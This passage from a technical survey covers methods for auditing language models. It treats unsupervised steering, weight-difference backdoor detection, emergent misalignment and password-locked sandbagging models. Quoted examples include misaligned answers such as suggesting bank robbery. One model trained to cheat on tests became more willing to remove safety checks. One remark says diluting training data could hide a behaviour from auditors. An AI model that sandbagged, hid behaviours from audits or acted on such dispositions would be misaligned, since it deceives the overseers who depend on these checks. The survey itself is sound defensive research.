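If the layers between $s$ and $t$ were linear, the search would return the singular directions of a matrix, strongest first. If the singular values were 5, 2 and 0.1 and $R = 3$, the first three vectors would change the later activations by 15, 6 and 0.3. Real layers are not linear, so the effect of a push need not be proportional to its size. Suppose a layer outputs 0 until a signal $x$ exceeds 2, and $x - 2$ after that. Starting from $x = 0$, a push of 1 does nothing, while a push of 3 changes the output by 1. A mechanism that suppresses a capability when the password is missing could have such a threshold, and a search with too small an $R$ would never cross it.

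The same objective can train a LoRA adapter of limited size at the early layer instead of a vector. Because the adapter's effect can vary with the input, it may produce behaviours that adding a constant vector cannot.

### Hundreds of vectors at once

Deep causal transcoding, a follow-up to unsupervised steering, learns many vectors together. It approximates the whole block of layers from $s$ to $t$ with a much smaller network:

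$$\Delta(\theta) \approx \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \alpha_\ell\,\sigma(\langle v_\ell, \theta\rangle)\,u_\ell.$$

Each $v_\ell$ is a direction at the early layer, $u_\ell$ is the change it causes at the later layer, and $\alpha_\ell$ is the strength of the connection. The function $\sigma$ is fixed in advance. With $\sigma(x) = x$, fitting the network amounts to a singular value decomposition of the block's slopes at $\theta = 0$. This describes only the effects of tiny pushes, so it would miss the threshold in the example above. The version with $\sigma(x) = e^x - 1$ also captures how the effect departs from a straight line as the push grows, and it worked best in practice.

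Training that version repeats a short cycle about ten times:

1. Make all the early directions $v_\ell$ perpendicular to each other.
2. Replace each $u_\ell$ with the change that a push of length $R$ along $v_\ell$ currently causes.
3. Replace each $v_\ell$ with the gradient that shows how to increase the change along the previous $u_\ell$.
4. Rescale every vector to length 1.

With one prompt and a model of seven billion weights, this produces 512 vectors in about 30 seconds on a single high-end GPU. The final vectors can overlap because the cycle makes them perpendicular only at its start. Even perpendicular vectors don't guarantee different behaviours. The small model Qwen1.5-1.8B, for example, has more than 800 perpendicular vectors that all make it write code.

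The most relevant test used a password-locked version of DeepSeek-Math-7B, which solved 3% of problems on a mathematics benchmark without the password and 65% with it. Deep causal transcoding learned 512 vectors from eight mathematics questions, without using their answers. The vector that scored best on 32 further questions raised accuracy on 100 test questions to 23%, recovering 32% of the gap between locked and unlocked performance.

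Choosing one vector out of 512 adds at most 9 bits of information, so the skill must have come from the locked model. The result shows that a search without labels can produce a useful direction, but the prompts were already mathematics questions, and the experimenter needed correct answers to choose among the vectors. With only 32 questions, the measured accuracy of a vector that truly solves 23% of problems has a standard error of over seven percentage points, so the experimenter may have missed a better one. The experiment covered only one model and one subject.

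### Subtracting the earlier weights

An investigator who also has the model from before fine-tuning can look at what changed. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the old weights from the new ones and decompose the difference for each matrix:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{post}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top.$$

As in TinyLoRA, $v_i$ is an input direction, $u_i$ is the matching output direction, and $\sigma_i$ is the scaling factor between them. The directions with the largest factors should reflect the most prominent things the model learned during fine-tuning.

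Zhong and Raghunathan took the top 20 directions from each of two matrices in every layer, or 1,280 directions in a model with 32 layers. They ran ordinary conversations through the model and measured the cosine similarity between its activations and each direction, which is 1 when the two point the same way and −1 when they point opposite ways. The lowest and highest values so far define a normal range for each direction. Their method, WeightWatch, flags any new input that produces a value outside one of these ranges, then widens the range to include that value.

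The false-alarm rate falls as the method processes more conversations. If $n$ ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the last one sets a new maximum along a given direction with a probability of about $1/n$, and a new minimum with the same probability. For $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

$$\frac{2t}{n}.$$

With 1,280 directions, that is 26% after 10,000 conversations but only 0.26% after a million.

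The detection rates below count an input as flagged if the method reacted at any point up to the end of the model's answer.

| Model | Inputs to detect | Flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoored, eight of nine set-ups | Prompts with the trigger | 93–100% | 0.20–0.70% |
| Backdoored, the remaining set-up | Prompts with the trigger | 67% | 0.24% |
| Trained to forget Harry Potter | Questions about Harry Potter | 91% | 1.79% |
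| Zephyr, trained to forget hazardous knowledge | Questions on that knowledge | 36% | 0.74% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained to produce nonsense on harmful topics | Questions on those topics | 95% | 0.90% |

The backdoor with the 67% rate had "2024" and "OpenAI" among its triggers. Zhong and Raghunathan believe these words were so common in the ordinary conversations that the normal range had already expanded to include the backdoor. Detection improved greatly when they used rarer trigger words.

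Even the low false-alarm rates would burden a busy service. If one input in 10,000 contains a trigger, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% produces about 50 false alarms for each real detection.

The decomposition seems to improve detection. On five backdoored models, WeightWatch flagged at least 98.7% of triggered prompts. A method that measured only how far the activations had moved from those of the original model flagged between 11.5% and 97.4%, at a similar false-alarm rate. Fine-tuning had added both refusals and a backdoor to those models, and a single distance cannot separate the two.

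### Recovering forgotten knowledge

Some of the directions also helped recover knowledge that fine-tuning had suppressed. Zephyr scored 63.7% on the biology part of WMDP before its unlearning training and 31.2% afterwards, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. When an input triggered an alarm, Zhong and Raghunathan removed the activations' component along the responsible direction, which raised the biology score to 39.7%. After they narrowed the normal ranges so that the intervention occurred more often, the score rose to 56.2%, while the MMLU score stayed at about 57%.

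The intervention recovered 77% of the gap in the final biology result and 39% on the cybersecurity part. The directions came from the weights alone and the intervention supplied no answers, so this is clearly elicitation. The narrower ranges raised the false-alarm rate from 0.94% to 8.54%, but that matters less to an auditor testing a model than to someone monitoring one in use.

Detecting a change doesn't guarantee that one can undo it. The method flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter, but steering the model restored only fragments of the knowledge. In one answer, the model named the series correctly but attributed it to R. L. Stine and placed one of the series' creatures on a planet called Hexaria.

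All these results depend on having the earlier weights. Zhong and Raghunathan also decomposed the fine-tuned weights directly, without subtracting the earlier ones. On the same five backdoored models, this method detected between 7% and 100% of triggered inputs, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. For the worst model, it flagged triggered inputs less often than ordinary ones.

An investigator with the earlier weights can also run the earlier model. In Zephyr's case, that would have revealed the missing biology knowledge without any decomposition. The weight difference is more useful for locating the suppression or for finding behaviour that fine-tuning added. The weight difference can't reveal a capability that pretraining created and fine-tuning didn't change, because the weights that produce it are the same in both models and cancel in the subtraction.

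### Auditing ordinary models

Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to look for unexpected effects of fine-tuning in OLMo 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They passed a million conversations through each model. For each direction, GPT-5.1 summarized ten conversations with very high similarity to it and ten with very low similarity, in at most ten words per group.

Emojis appeared in the summaries of 26 directions in Qwen, two in Llama and one in OLMo. On 50 prompts where emojis would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The audit therefore found a real habit of Qwen's, but OLMo used emojis more often than Llama despite having fewer emoji directions. All three models also had a few directions associated with writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. About 0.1% of OLMo's fine-tuning data, which is public, concerned Midjourney.

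The audit missed other topics. Political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of OLMo's fine-tuning data, but none of the summaries mentioned it. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the data may not have changed the model's behaviour. Summarising may also have dropped the topic, so the lack of a political direction is weak evidence about the data's effect.

The audit can find only behaviours that occur in the conversations. If no conversation contains a backdoor's trigger, activations along the corresponding direction will stay within their normal range.

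### Traces on unrelated text

Some fine-tuning leaves a trace even on text that has nothing to do with it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 random web texts through a fine-tuned model and its predecessor. They averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens, using the middle layer:

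$$\bar{\delta}_j = \text{mean}\left(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_j^{\text{original}}\right).$$

This compares activations instead of weights, but computing it still requires both models.

They interpreted each difference vector in two ways. The first, Patchscope, inserts the vector into a model and records which tokens the model then predicts. The second adds a scaled copy of the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary requests. For a model trained on false facts about baking, Patchscope produced words such as "Culinary", and adding the scaled vector made the model answer a request for a joke with text about a cake-baking method.

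They tested this on 33 models, fine-tuned from seven base models with between one billion and 32 billion weights. Some had learned false facts or a secret word, and others had learned to give bad advice (misalignment directions are covered under latent dispositions). A GPT-5 agent that received the readings and could ask both models five questions identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases, and in 82% without asking any questions. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

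These numbers are hit rates, so an auditor would also need to know how often the agent infers a special purpose in a model that has none.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, the model can lower its loss by activating something related to baking whatever the input. This resembles the shared part of the LoRA updates that Gröger and colleagues isolated. When Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned activations along $\bar{\delta}$ with the original ones, the loss rose on the fine-tuning data, while on ordinary text it fell for two of the three models.

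Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the trace. With equal amounts of ordinary text and the original training data, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 out of 5, the threshold for identifying the broad purpose. Broad chat training left little or no trace. The 91% figure therefore applies to models with unusually narrow training. Someone who wanted to hide a behaviour could dilute the data, although some models then learned the false facts less well.

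### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

Parameter decomposition tries to divide a single trained model into parts that do separate jobs. It therefore needs no earlier copy. The parts are vectors in parameter space that add up to the model's weights:

$$\theta = \sum_c P_c.$$

There are infinitely many ways to write a vector as a sum, so the method needs a criterion for choosing one. It selects parts so that the network needs only a few of them for any given input. If a network does both addition and translation, for example, a good decomposition has some parts whose removal during addition doesn't change the answer.

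Attribution-based parameter decomposition, the first of these methods, uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributes to an output. It then trains the parts so that the few with the largest contributions reproduce the output on their own. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) calls this method impractical because it takes a lot of computation and is sensitive to its settings.

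Their replacement removes parts by random amounts. It splits each weight matrix into simple pieces, and an auxiliary network estimates the importance $g_c(x)$ of piece $c$ for input $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each piece by

$$m_c = g_c(x) + (1 - g_c(x))\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength. A piece with an importance of 0 gets a random strength, and one with 0.6 gets a strength between 0.6 and 1. Training rewards decompositions that preserve the model's output under these changes while marking as few pieces as possible as important.

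Random strengths may miss a combination that disrupts the output. For example, two pieces might compensate for each other under most random settings but matter when both are absent. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) therefore adds an adversarial search for such combinations. It also describes the earlier work as mostly limited to toy models, with one application to parts of a larger model and none to a whole language model.

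*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) appears to use the largest models in this line of work, testing decomposition methods on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B. Its method scored higher than an adapted version of the adversarial method on both reported measures in all three models. This result shows progress at this scale, but it doesn't establish that the pieces correspond to separate capabilities.

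For each input, local loss landscape decomposition computes a gradient that measures how small changes in the weights would move the model's output away from a reference output. It then looks for a set of directions in parameter space such that a few of them are enough to reconstruct the gradient for any one input. Inputs that use the same mechanism should share directions. POLCA is loosely similar, but it starts from Hessian directions and follows them through training.

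*Gradient Atoms* (2026) applies a sparse decomposition to the gradients of a fine-tuning dataset to find update directions that groups of documents share, without anyone naming a behaviour first. The clearest directions matched recognizable types of task and worked as steering vectors. The method requires the fine-tuning data, which makes it more useful to the developer than to an outside auditor.

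Like POLCA, all these decompositions learn only from the inputs that the investigator supplies, so a password-locked skill would be hard to isolate without the password. In a decomposition whose parts must add up to the original weights, the skill would end up among parts that seem unimportant on every supplied input. The investigator could examine those parts, but they would also contain everything else that the supplied inputs never use.

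### Checking what a direction does

Researchers often compare a direction with random directions of the same length as a control. But for a vector found by unsupervised steering, a larger effect on later activations proves little, because the search selected the vector for that effect. A fairer comparison measures something the search did not optimize, such as the accuracy of the model's answers to new questions.

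Random directions are also a weak baseline because, as Minder and colleagues point out, a random vector may fall almost entirely in directions that barely affect later layers. They ran ordinary chats through the original model and took the difference between its activations at two random positions. Since the model produced both sets of activations, their difference is more likely to lie in directions it uses. These difference vectors had larger effects than fully random ones, though the effects were still close to zero in most models. An investigator should rescale the difference vectors to the candidate's length before comparing their effects.

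The vector's length matters because a short vector may not cross a threshold and a long one may turn any answer into nonsense. Deep causal transcoding chooses the length $R$ by pushing along random directions and increasing $R$ until the result departs from a linear prediction by a preset amount. Minder and colleagues instead used a language model to grade the text and searched for the largest push that still gave coherent answers. Coherence is only a minimum requirement, since a vector may make the model write fluently about cats without revealing anything useful.

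The effect should also carry over to prompts that the search did not use. A vector found on one prompt may work only because of that prompt's wording. If the same vector changes the model's behaviour consistently on unrelated prompts, it more likely corresponds to something general.

Finding the vectors took half a minute of computation, but reading their outputs would take a person far longer. With 512 vectors and 20 prompts each, there are 10,240 answers, which would take about 85 hours to read at 30 seconds per answer.

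Summarizing the conversations automatically saves work but can leave out what the investigator is looking for. Zhong and Raghunathan found that two of the ten most extreme conversations along one direction in Llama, including the most extreme, were about Chinese politics. The other eight covered subjects such as programming and nutrition. The ten-word summary mentioned only that the texts broke off mid-sentence.

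Some capabilities are also hard to notice by reading the model's outputs. A vector that unlocks mathematical ability may make more answers correct without changing their style, so someone skimming for unusual behaviour would miss it unless they checked the calculations.

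## Detecting latent dispositions

An investigator can test a model for a hidden skill in mathematics by counting correct answers, but a disposition has no correct answers, so someone has to define the behaviour, ask questions that could elicit it, and grade the responses. Successfully training a model to show a behaviour is also weak evidence that the disposition was already latent, because training can produce almost any behaviour. For example, the shift adapters of Gröger and colleagues produced an arbitrary cipher as well as a habit of answering in French. How little training a behaviour needs and how far it spreads beyond the training examples are more informative.

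Researchers have studied this most closely in emergent misalignment, where a model trained on harmful answers in one narrow field starts giving malicious answers in unrelated fields. Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions, such as promoting crime or saying it wants to control people.

### From insecure code to general malice

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Models trained on matched control data did not (Rao, Gong et al., *An Emergent Mirage*, 2026).

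Wang and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions for each field, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Models fine-tuned on wrong answers from any of the fields became broadly misaligned, but models fine-tuned on correct answers did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

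A second language model usually grades the answers. In many of these studies it scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if its alignment is below 30 and its coherence is above some minimum. The coherence minimum excludes alarming nonsense from a model that training has broken. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) graded 200 answers by hand for evilness and found a correlation of only 0.60 with their automatic judge. Because such grades are rough, small differences in misalignment rates between studies mean little.

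Fine-tuning appears to do more than wear away the model's safety training. Wang and colleagues found similarly high misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that emergently misaligned models can also still refuse such requests. The change shows up mainly in how they answer harmless questions.

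Broad misalignment can also arise without written demonstrations. It appeared when Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. They take this as a sign that general misalignment is "easy to specify", since a reward is a single number and doesn't describe malice. But a long series of rewards can add up to a lot of information, so this result doesn't set as tight a limit as TinyLoRA's 208 bits did.

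### One direction for several fine-tunes

Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest setting that still shows the effect. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner's group found it in models with as few as half a billion weights, and after training a single rank-1 LoRA adapter on one weight matrix. Models with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, while 99% of their answers remained coherent.

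For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 1 has 8,192 numbers. At 16 bits each they can hold about 131,000 bits, which is plenty of room for taught content, so the adapter's size alone doesn't show that the model already had the disposition. Its form tells us more. The adapter changes the matrix's output for the activations $z$ by

$$\Delta W z = s\,b\,(a^\top z),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two trained vectors and $s$ is a fixed scale. Whatever the question, the adapter can only push the output along $b$, more or less strongly, and the rest of the model turns that push into malicious answers on many subjects.

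Soligo and colleagues (2025) then asked whether separate fine-tunes use the same direction. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, they averaged a model's activations $h$ over misaligned answers and over aligned ones, and took the difference:

$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{misaligned}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{aligned}).$$

Adding this vector to an ordinary model's activations made the model misaligned. Several misaligned models that had been trained differently became better aligned when the component along this vector was removed from their activations. Li and colleagues report that the directions from different fine-tunes mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8.

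Similar activations could still come from different parts of the network. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) compared three versions of the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one fine-tuned on dangerous medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless advice about extreme sports. They looked at attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. They copied one head's output at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original's activations towards the misalignment direction.

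Of 368 candidate heads, three appeared in the top five for all three models. If the lists were unrelated, the expected number of common heads would be $5^3/368^2$, or about 0.001. That baseline makes the overlap look more significant than it is, since some heads probably have large effects in any fine-tune of this model. A better test is to replace the outputs of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with those from the original model and count the misaligned answers.

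| Training data | No heads restored | Five selected heads restored | Random heads in the same layers restored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The selected heads matter, especially in the financial and sports models. In the medical model, random heads account for about a third of the reduction. Each rate is based on only nine questions, with 16 answers to each. Haseeb and Tahir also used only the medical model's answers as examples to define their directions, so the directions may partly reflect that model's style.

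### Where the shared direction breaks down

All three of these fine-tunes, and much of the evidence for a convergent direction, used people's requests for advice. Li and colleagues tried data in other formats. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but the directions from medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular, at −0.04. Format seems to matter even when the content stays the same. When they rewrote the bad medical advice as code, the new direction in a Qwen model had a similarity of only 0.46 with the original. Data in code format also produced less misalignment than the same content in advice format, with an average drop of 52.5%.

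Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 15.28%, whereas removing the medical model's own direction lowered it to 1.30%. This is only one pair of fine-tunes of one model, but it shows that no single direction works for every fine-tune. An investigator who tests only for the medical-advice direction could miss a model that learned its misalignment from code.

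### Persona features

Wang and colleagues searched for the relevant directions without assuming that there was only one. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to write activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. They trained it on activations from GPT-4o's pretraining data, which gave 2.1 million features. The search then had four steps:

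1. Measure how strongly each feature is active on 44 test questions, before and after fine-tuning on bad advice.
2. Keep the 1,000 features whose activity rose most.
3. Add each one to the original model's activations and check whether malicious answers appear.
4. Read the documents that activate the most effective features.

Of the ten features that remained, the strongest, called the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

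The feature's activity also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one, but this is weaker evidence, since the researchers chose the feature for its rise in misaligned models. The stronger evidence is that its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

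Training on bad advice also weakens other features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) describes one that is most active at the start of the assistant's answers. Restoring it reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models, with under 1% of answers incoherent. Many of the features that best restored alignment did little to misalign the original model when subtracted, so losing the usual assistant character is probably only part of the cause of misalignment.

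The approach also works on open models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) induced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models by adding a single feature.

### Why training finds the general solution

A model could learn to give bad medical advice and stay harmless on everything else. To obtain such a model, Soligo and colleagues (2026) added a penalty for changing the model's other behaviour. In outline, the training loss becomes

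$$L = L_{\text{medical}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{KL}(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\right].$$

The KL divergence here measures how far the new model's predictions $p_\theta$ are from the original's $p_0$ on questions $x$ from other fields, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The narrow solution therefore exists, but training without the penalty doesn't find it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues found the general solution much easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability.

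A toy example shows what this could mean. Let $a$ be the distance moved along a direction that makes all advice worse, and $b$ the distance along one that affects only medical advice. Suppose that the general direction is twice as effective, so that

$$L_{\text{medical}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(2a + b - 1)^2.$$

| Solution | $a$ | $b$ | Length of the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
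| Narrow only | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Found by gradient descent from zero | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.45 |

All three solutions have zero loss on the medical data. Gradient descent moves twice as far along the general direction because the slope is twice as steep there. The general solution is more efficient than the narrow one, since a change half as long achieves the same loss. It is also more stable in one sense, because adding random noise in proportion to the length of each change raises the loss four times as much for the narrow solution. A penalty on $a$ leaves only the narrow solution.

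Zhang and colleagues looked for a less harmful solution by varying the learning-rate schedule instead. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice under several schedules and found no run that was meaningfully better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased as the training loss fell. Varying the schedule is a limited way to explore the loss landscape, though, and the results with the KL penalty show that other solutions exist.

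### What pretraining contributes

The general direction may be more effective because it builds on a representation learned in pretraining. A model trained on many stories about villains must have some way to represent a malicious speaker, and strengthening that representation makes bad medical advice more likely. It also makes malicious responses on other topics more likely, because the representation is not specific to medicine. Alternatively, fine-tuning itself may create the broad tendency.

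Steering gives the clearest evidence for preparation. The autoencoder learned its 2.1 million features from pretraining data, and choosing one of them takes about 21 bits, plus a few for the steering strength. That is far too few bits to describe malicious behaviour on many subjects, so most of that behaviour must already have been in GPT-4o. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the sources of their features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

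Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the weights directly in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They scored each weight $W_{ij}$ by

$$I_{ij} = W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}},$$

where $L$ is the loss on misaligned answers from a fine-tuned model. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by about $-I_{ij}$, so a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 supports those answers, and removing it raises the loss by 0.1. They set a small number of such weights to zero, sparing those important for ordinary tasks, and only then fine-tuned the model on bad advice. The model still learned the narrow behaviour but became much less misaligned elsewhere. Weights chosen for one field often protected against training in another, while removing random weights had no such effect.

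The broad tendency therefore depends partly on weights that existed before fine-tuning. Orgad and colleagues claim that these weights are necessary but not that they are sufficient, since deleting the rest would destroy the model.

Pretraining text can also change a disposition directly. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied how the training text portrayed AI. With ordinary data, a model chose the misaligned option in 45% of multiple-choice scenarios. When about 1% of the training text described AI systems behaving well, the rate fell to 9%, and much of the difference persisted after safety training. Adding text about misbehaving AI raised the rate only to 51%, and after safety training that model was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary data.

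Fine-tuning still determines much of the outcome. Li and colleagues found that a question elicits more evil answers the closer its activations in the original model are to those of the training data. The correlation between distance and evil answers averaged −0.73. They averaged the scores over groups of questions and chose the best layer for each model, both of which strengthen the correlation. They argue that this rules out a general evil persona, because models prompted to be evil showed no such pattern on average. But the prompted models differed widely. In Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 with the evil prompt and −0.65 after fine-tuning. A persona that becomes active only on questions resembling the training data would also fit their results.

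Zhang and colleagues found a weak correlation, about 0.3, between a pretrained model's scores and those of its misaligned fine-tuned version on the same questions. Most plausibly, pretraining supplies representations of malicious behaviour, and the fine-tuning data determines which of them become active and on which questions.

### Subtracting opposite fine-tunes

An investigator who can name a disposition can also look for its direction in parameter space. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2026), Fierro and Roger fine-tune one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another towards its opposite, then subtract the two weight changes:

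$$w = (\theta_+ - \theta_0) - (\theta_- - \theta_0) = \theta_+ - \theta_-.$$

Suppose that training on bad advice changes two weights by $(3, 2)$ and training on good advice changes them by $(3, -2)$. The shared 3, which might reflect the style of the answers, cancels, and the difference $w$ is $(0, 4)$. Adding a multiple of $w$ to a model's weights should strengthen its tendency to give bad advice, and subtracting one should weaken it. Unlike the decomposition of Zhong and Raghunathan, this method requires someone to choose the behaviour first.

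The developer can also use $w$ to monitor later training, by computing the cosine similarity between $w$ and the weight change from each stage. In the example, a change of $(1, 2)$ has a similarity of 0.89 and a change of $(3, 0)$ has a similarity of 0. Orgad and colleagues report that, in Fierro and Roger's experiments, the updates that cause emergent misalignment aligned with shared directions of this kind. Two random changes to seven billion weights would typically have a similarity of about 0.00001, so almost any real fine-tune could look significant compared with random changes. Harmless fine-tunes of the same model are a better baseline.

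A weight direction can also remain after the behaviour has largely disappeared. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes models with a steering direction built into their weights. Further fine-tuning reversed an average of 0.4% of that edit, and at most 2%, even when the behaviour largely reverted. Most of the new changes along the edited direction neither undid nor strengthened the edit. A monitor that checked only for the edit would have reported a disposition that the model had largely stopped showing.

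Rao and colleagues found a similar mismatch between weights and behaviour during training. Earlier work had linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden turn in the adapter's weights. Rao's team trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. The turn appeared near step 200 of the first phase but not in the later phases, and it didn't consistently track the model's behaviour.

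### Cheap to activate or already at work

This evidence shows that a small amount of training can activate a malicious disposition, not that an ordinary model is secretly malicious. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment in models trained on correct advice. Since a small amount of training can activate the disposition in several model families, an auditor who makes a model malicious with a rank-1 adapter has learned little about that model in particular.

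The change may be just as easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 120 examples of secure code. Rao and colleagues at first saw an even faster recovery, after 40 examples of good financial advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths. Researchers who use the number of examples to measure how close a disposition lies should first match surface features such as length.

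An investigator looking for a disposition that is already active needs signs of it in the model as it stands. The closest case is a version of GPT-4o that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on programming tests. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a version trained without cheating. Other tests then showed that the cheating model was more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks. The feature's higher activity was a sign of a problem that the main test missed, although the researchers already knew how they had trained the model and had an honest version for comparison.

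## Checking the methods on models with a known hidden capability

When a search finds no hidden capability in an ordinary model, the model may not have one, or the search may have missed it. Researchers therefore test their methods on models in which they have hidden a capability themselves. They know the right answer for each test model, so they can count misses and false alarms.

### Building and scoring a test model

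The standard test model is the password-locked model. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues made such models by fine-tuning a strong model on the data

$$D = \{(x,\ y_{\text{weak}})\} \cup \{(\text{pwd} + x + \text{pwd},\ y_{\text{strong}})\}.$$

Here $x$ is a problem, $y_{\text{weak}}$ is an answer from a much weaker model, and $y_{\text{strong}}$ is a good answer. The trained model answers well only when the password appears both before and after the problem. The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" 80% of the weak examples had some other text in place of the password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so that other added sentences would not unlock the model.

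They locked seven-billion-parameter models on programming, mathematics, critiquing faulty code and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. For the first three tasks, a one-billion-parameter model produced the weak answers.

Anyone who knows the password can measure the model's hidden capability, so the unlocked score is a clear ceiling for calculating how much of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores a method recovers.

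The method under test must not use the password, since a real auditor would not have it. This affects methods that compare a model's honest and sandbagging states. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) avoids using the password by writing the opening of the locked model's response for it. This recovers part of the hidden capability, so the resulting state can stand in for the honest one.

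### How little training opens the lock

On tasks with long answers, training on a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations. An MMLU answer is one of four letters and carries at most 2 bits, while Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer is more informative and harder to memorize.

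Code criticism was an exception: training on reference critiques left the model well short of its unlocked score, while training on critiques from the strong model used to build the lock brought it close to that score. The locked model probably could not imitate the reference critiques well. An auditor does not have such ideal demonstrations and could easily mistake this shortfall for the limit of the model's ability.

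Demonstrations from one subject often unlocked the model's capabilities in others. In mathematics, 512 demonstrations from one area worked as well as 512 from all areas. Unlocking also transferred between mathematics and programming and, less evenly, between the subjects of MMLU. It still transferred when each subject had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with. This would help an auditor who has demonstrations only for a related, harmless subject, but a later experiment found a lock that such demonstrations did not remove.

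Training may unlock some of the hidden capability by disrupting the lock, regardless of what the demonstrations contain. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on the weak model's own answers, accuracy still rose slightly on two of the four tasks, though much less than with good demonstrations. An auditor can run the same control to see how much accuracy rises from training even without good demonstrations.

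These locks may also be unusually easy to remove, because fine-tuning tends to leave the original routine intact, as Jain and colleagues found in their counting models. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models with 18 million weights to apply a series of simple functions to four numbers. They built the lock into some models from the start of training and added it to others later. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as the others, but still only a small number of demonstrations.

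### When nobody can write a good demonstration

An auditor who can't solve the problems may have to fine-tune the model on a weaker model's answers. When Greenblatt and colleagues did this with answers from Llama 7B, the locked models became more accurate than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their unlocked scores, however many answers the researchers added. The researchers point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which looked for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

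An auditor who can recognize a right answer but not produce one can use reinforcement learning instead. Greenblatt and colleagues used a simple form called expert iteration. In each of 50 rounds, the model wrote 640 answers, and the researchers trained it on the best 64. The method recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and code criticism. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model that almost never solved a problem.

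Suppose a locked model solves one problem in 1,000. The chance that 640 attempts contain no correct answer is

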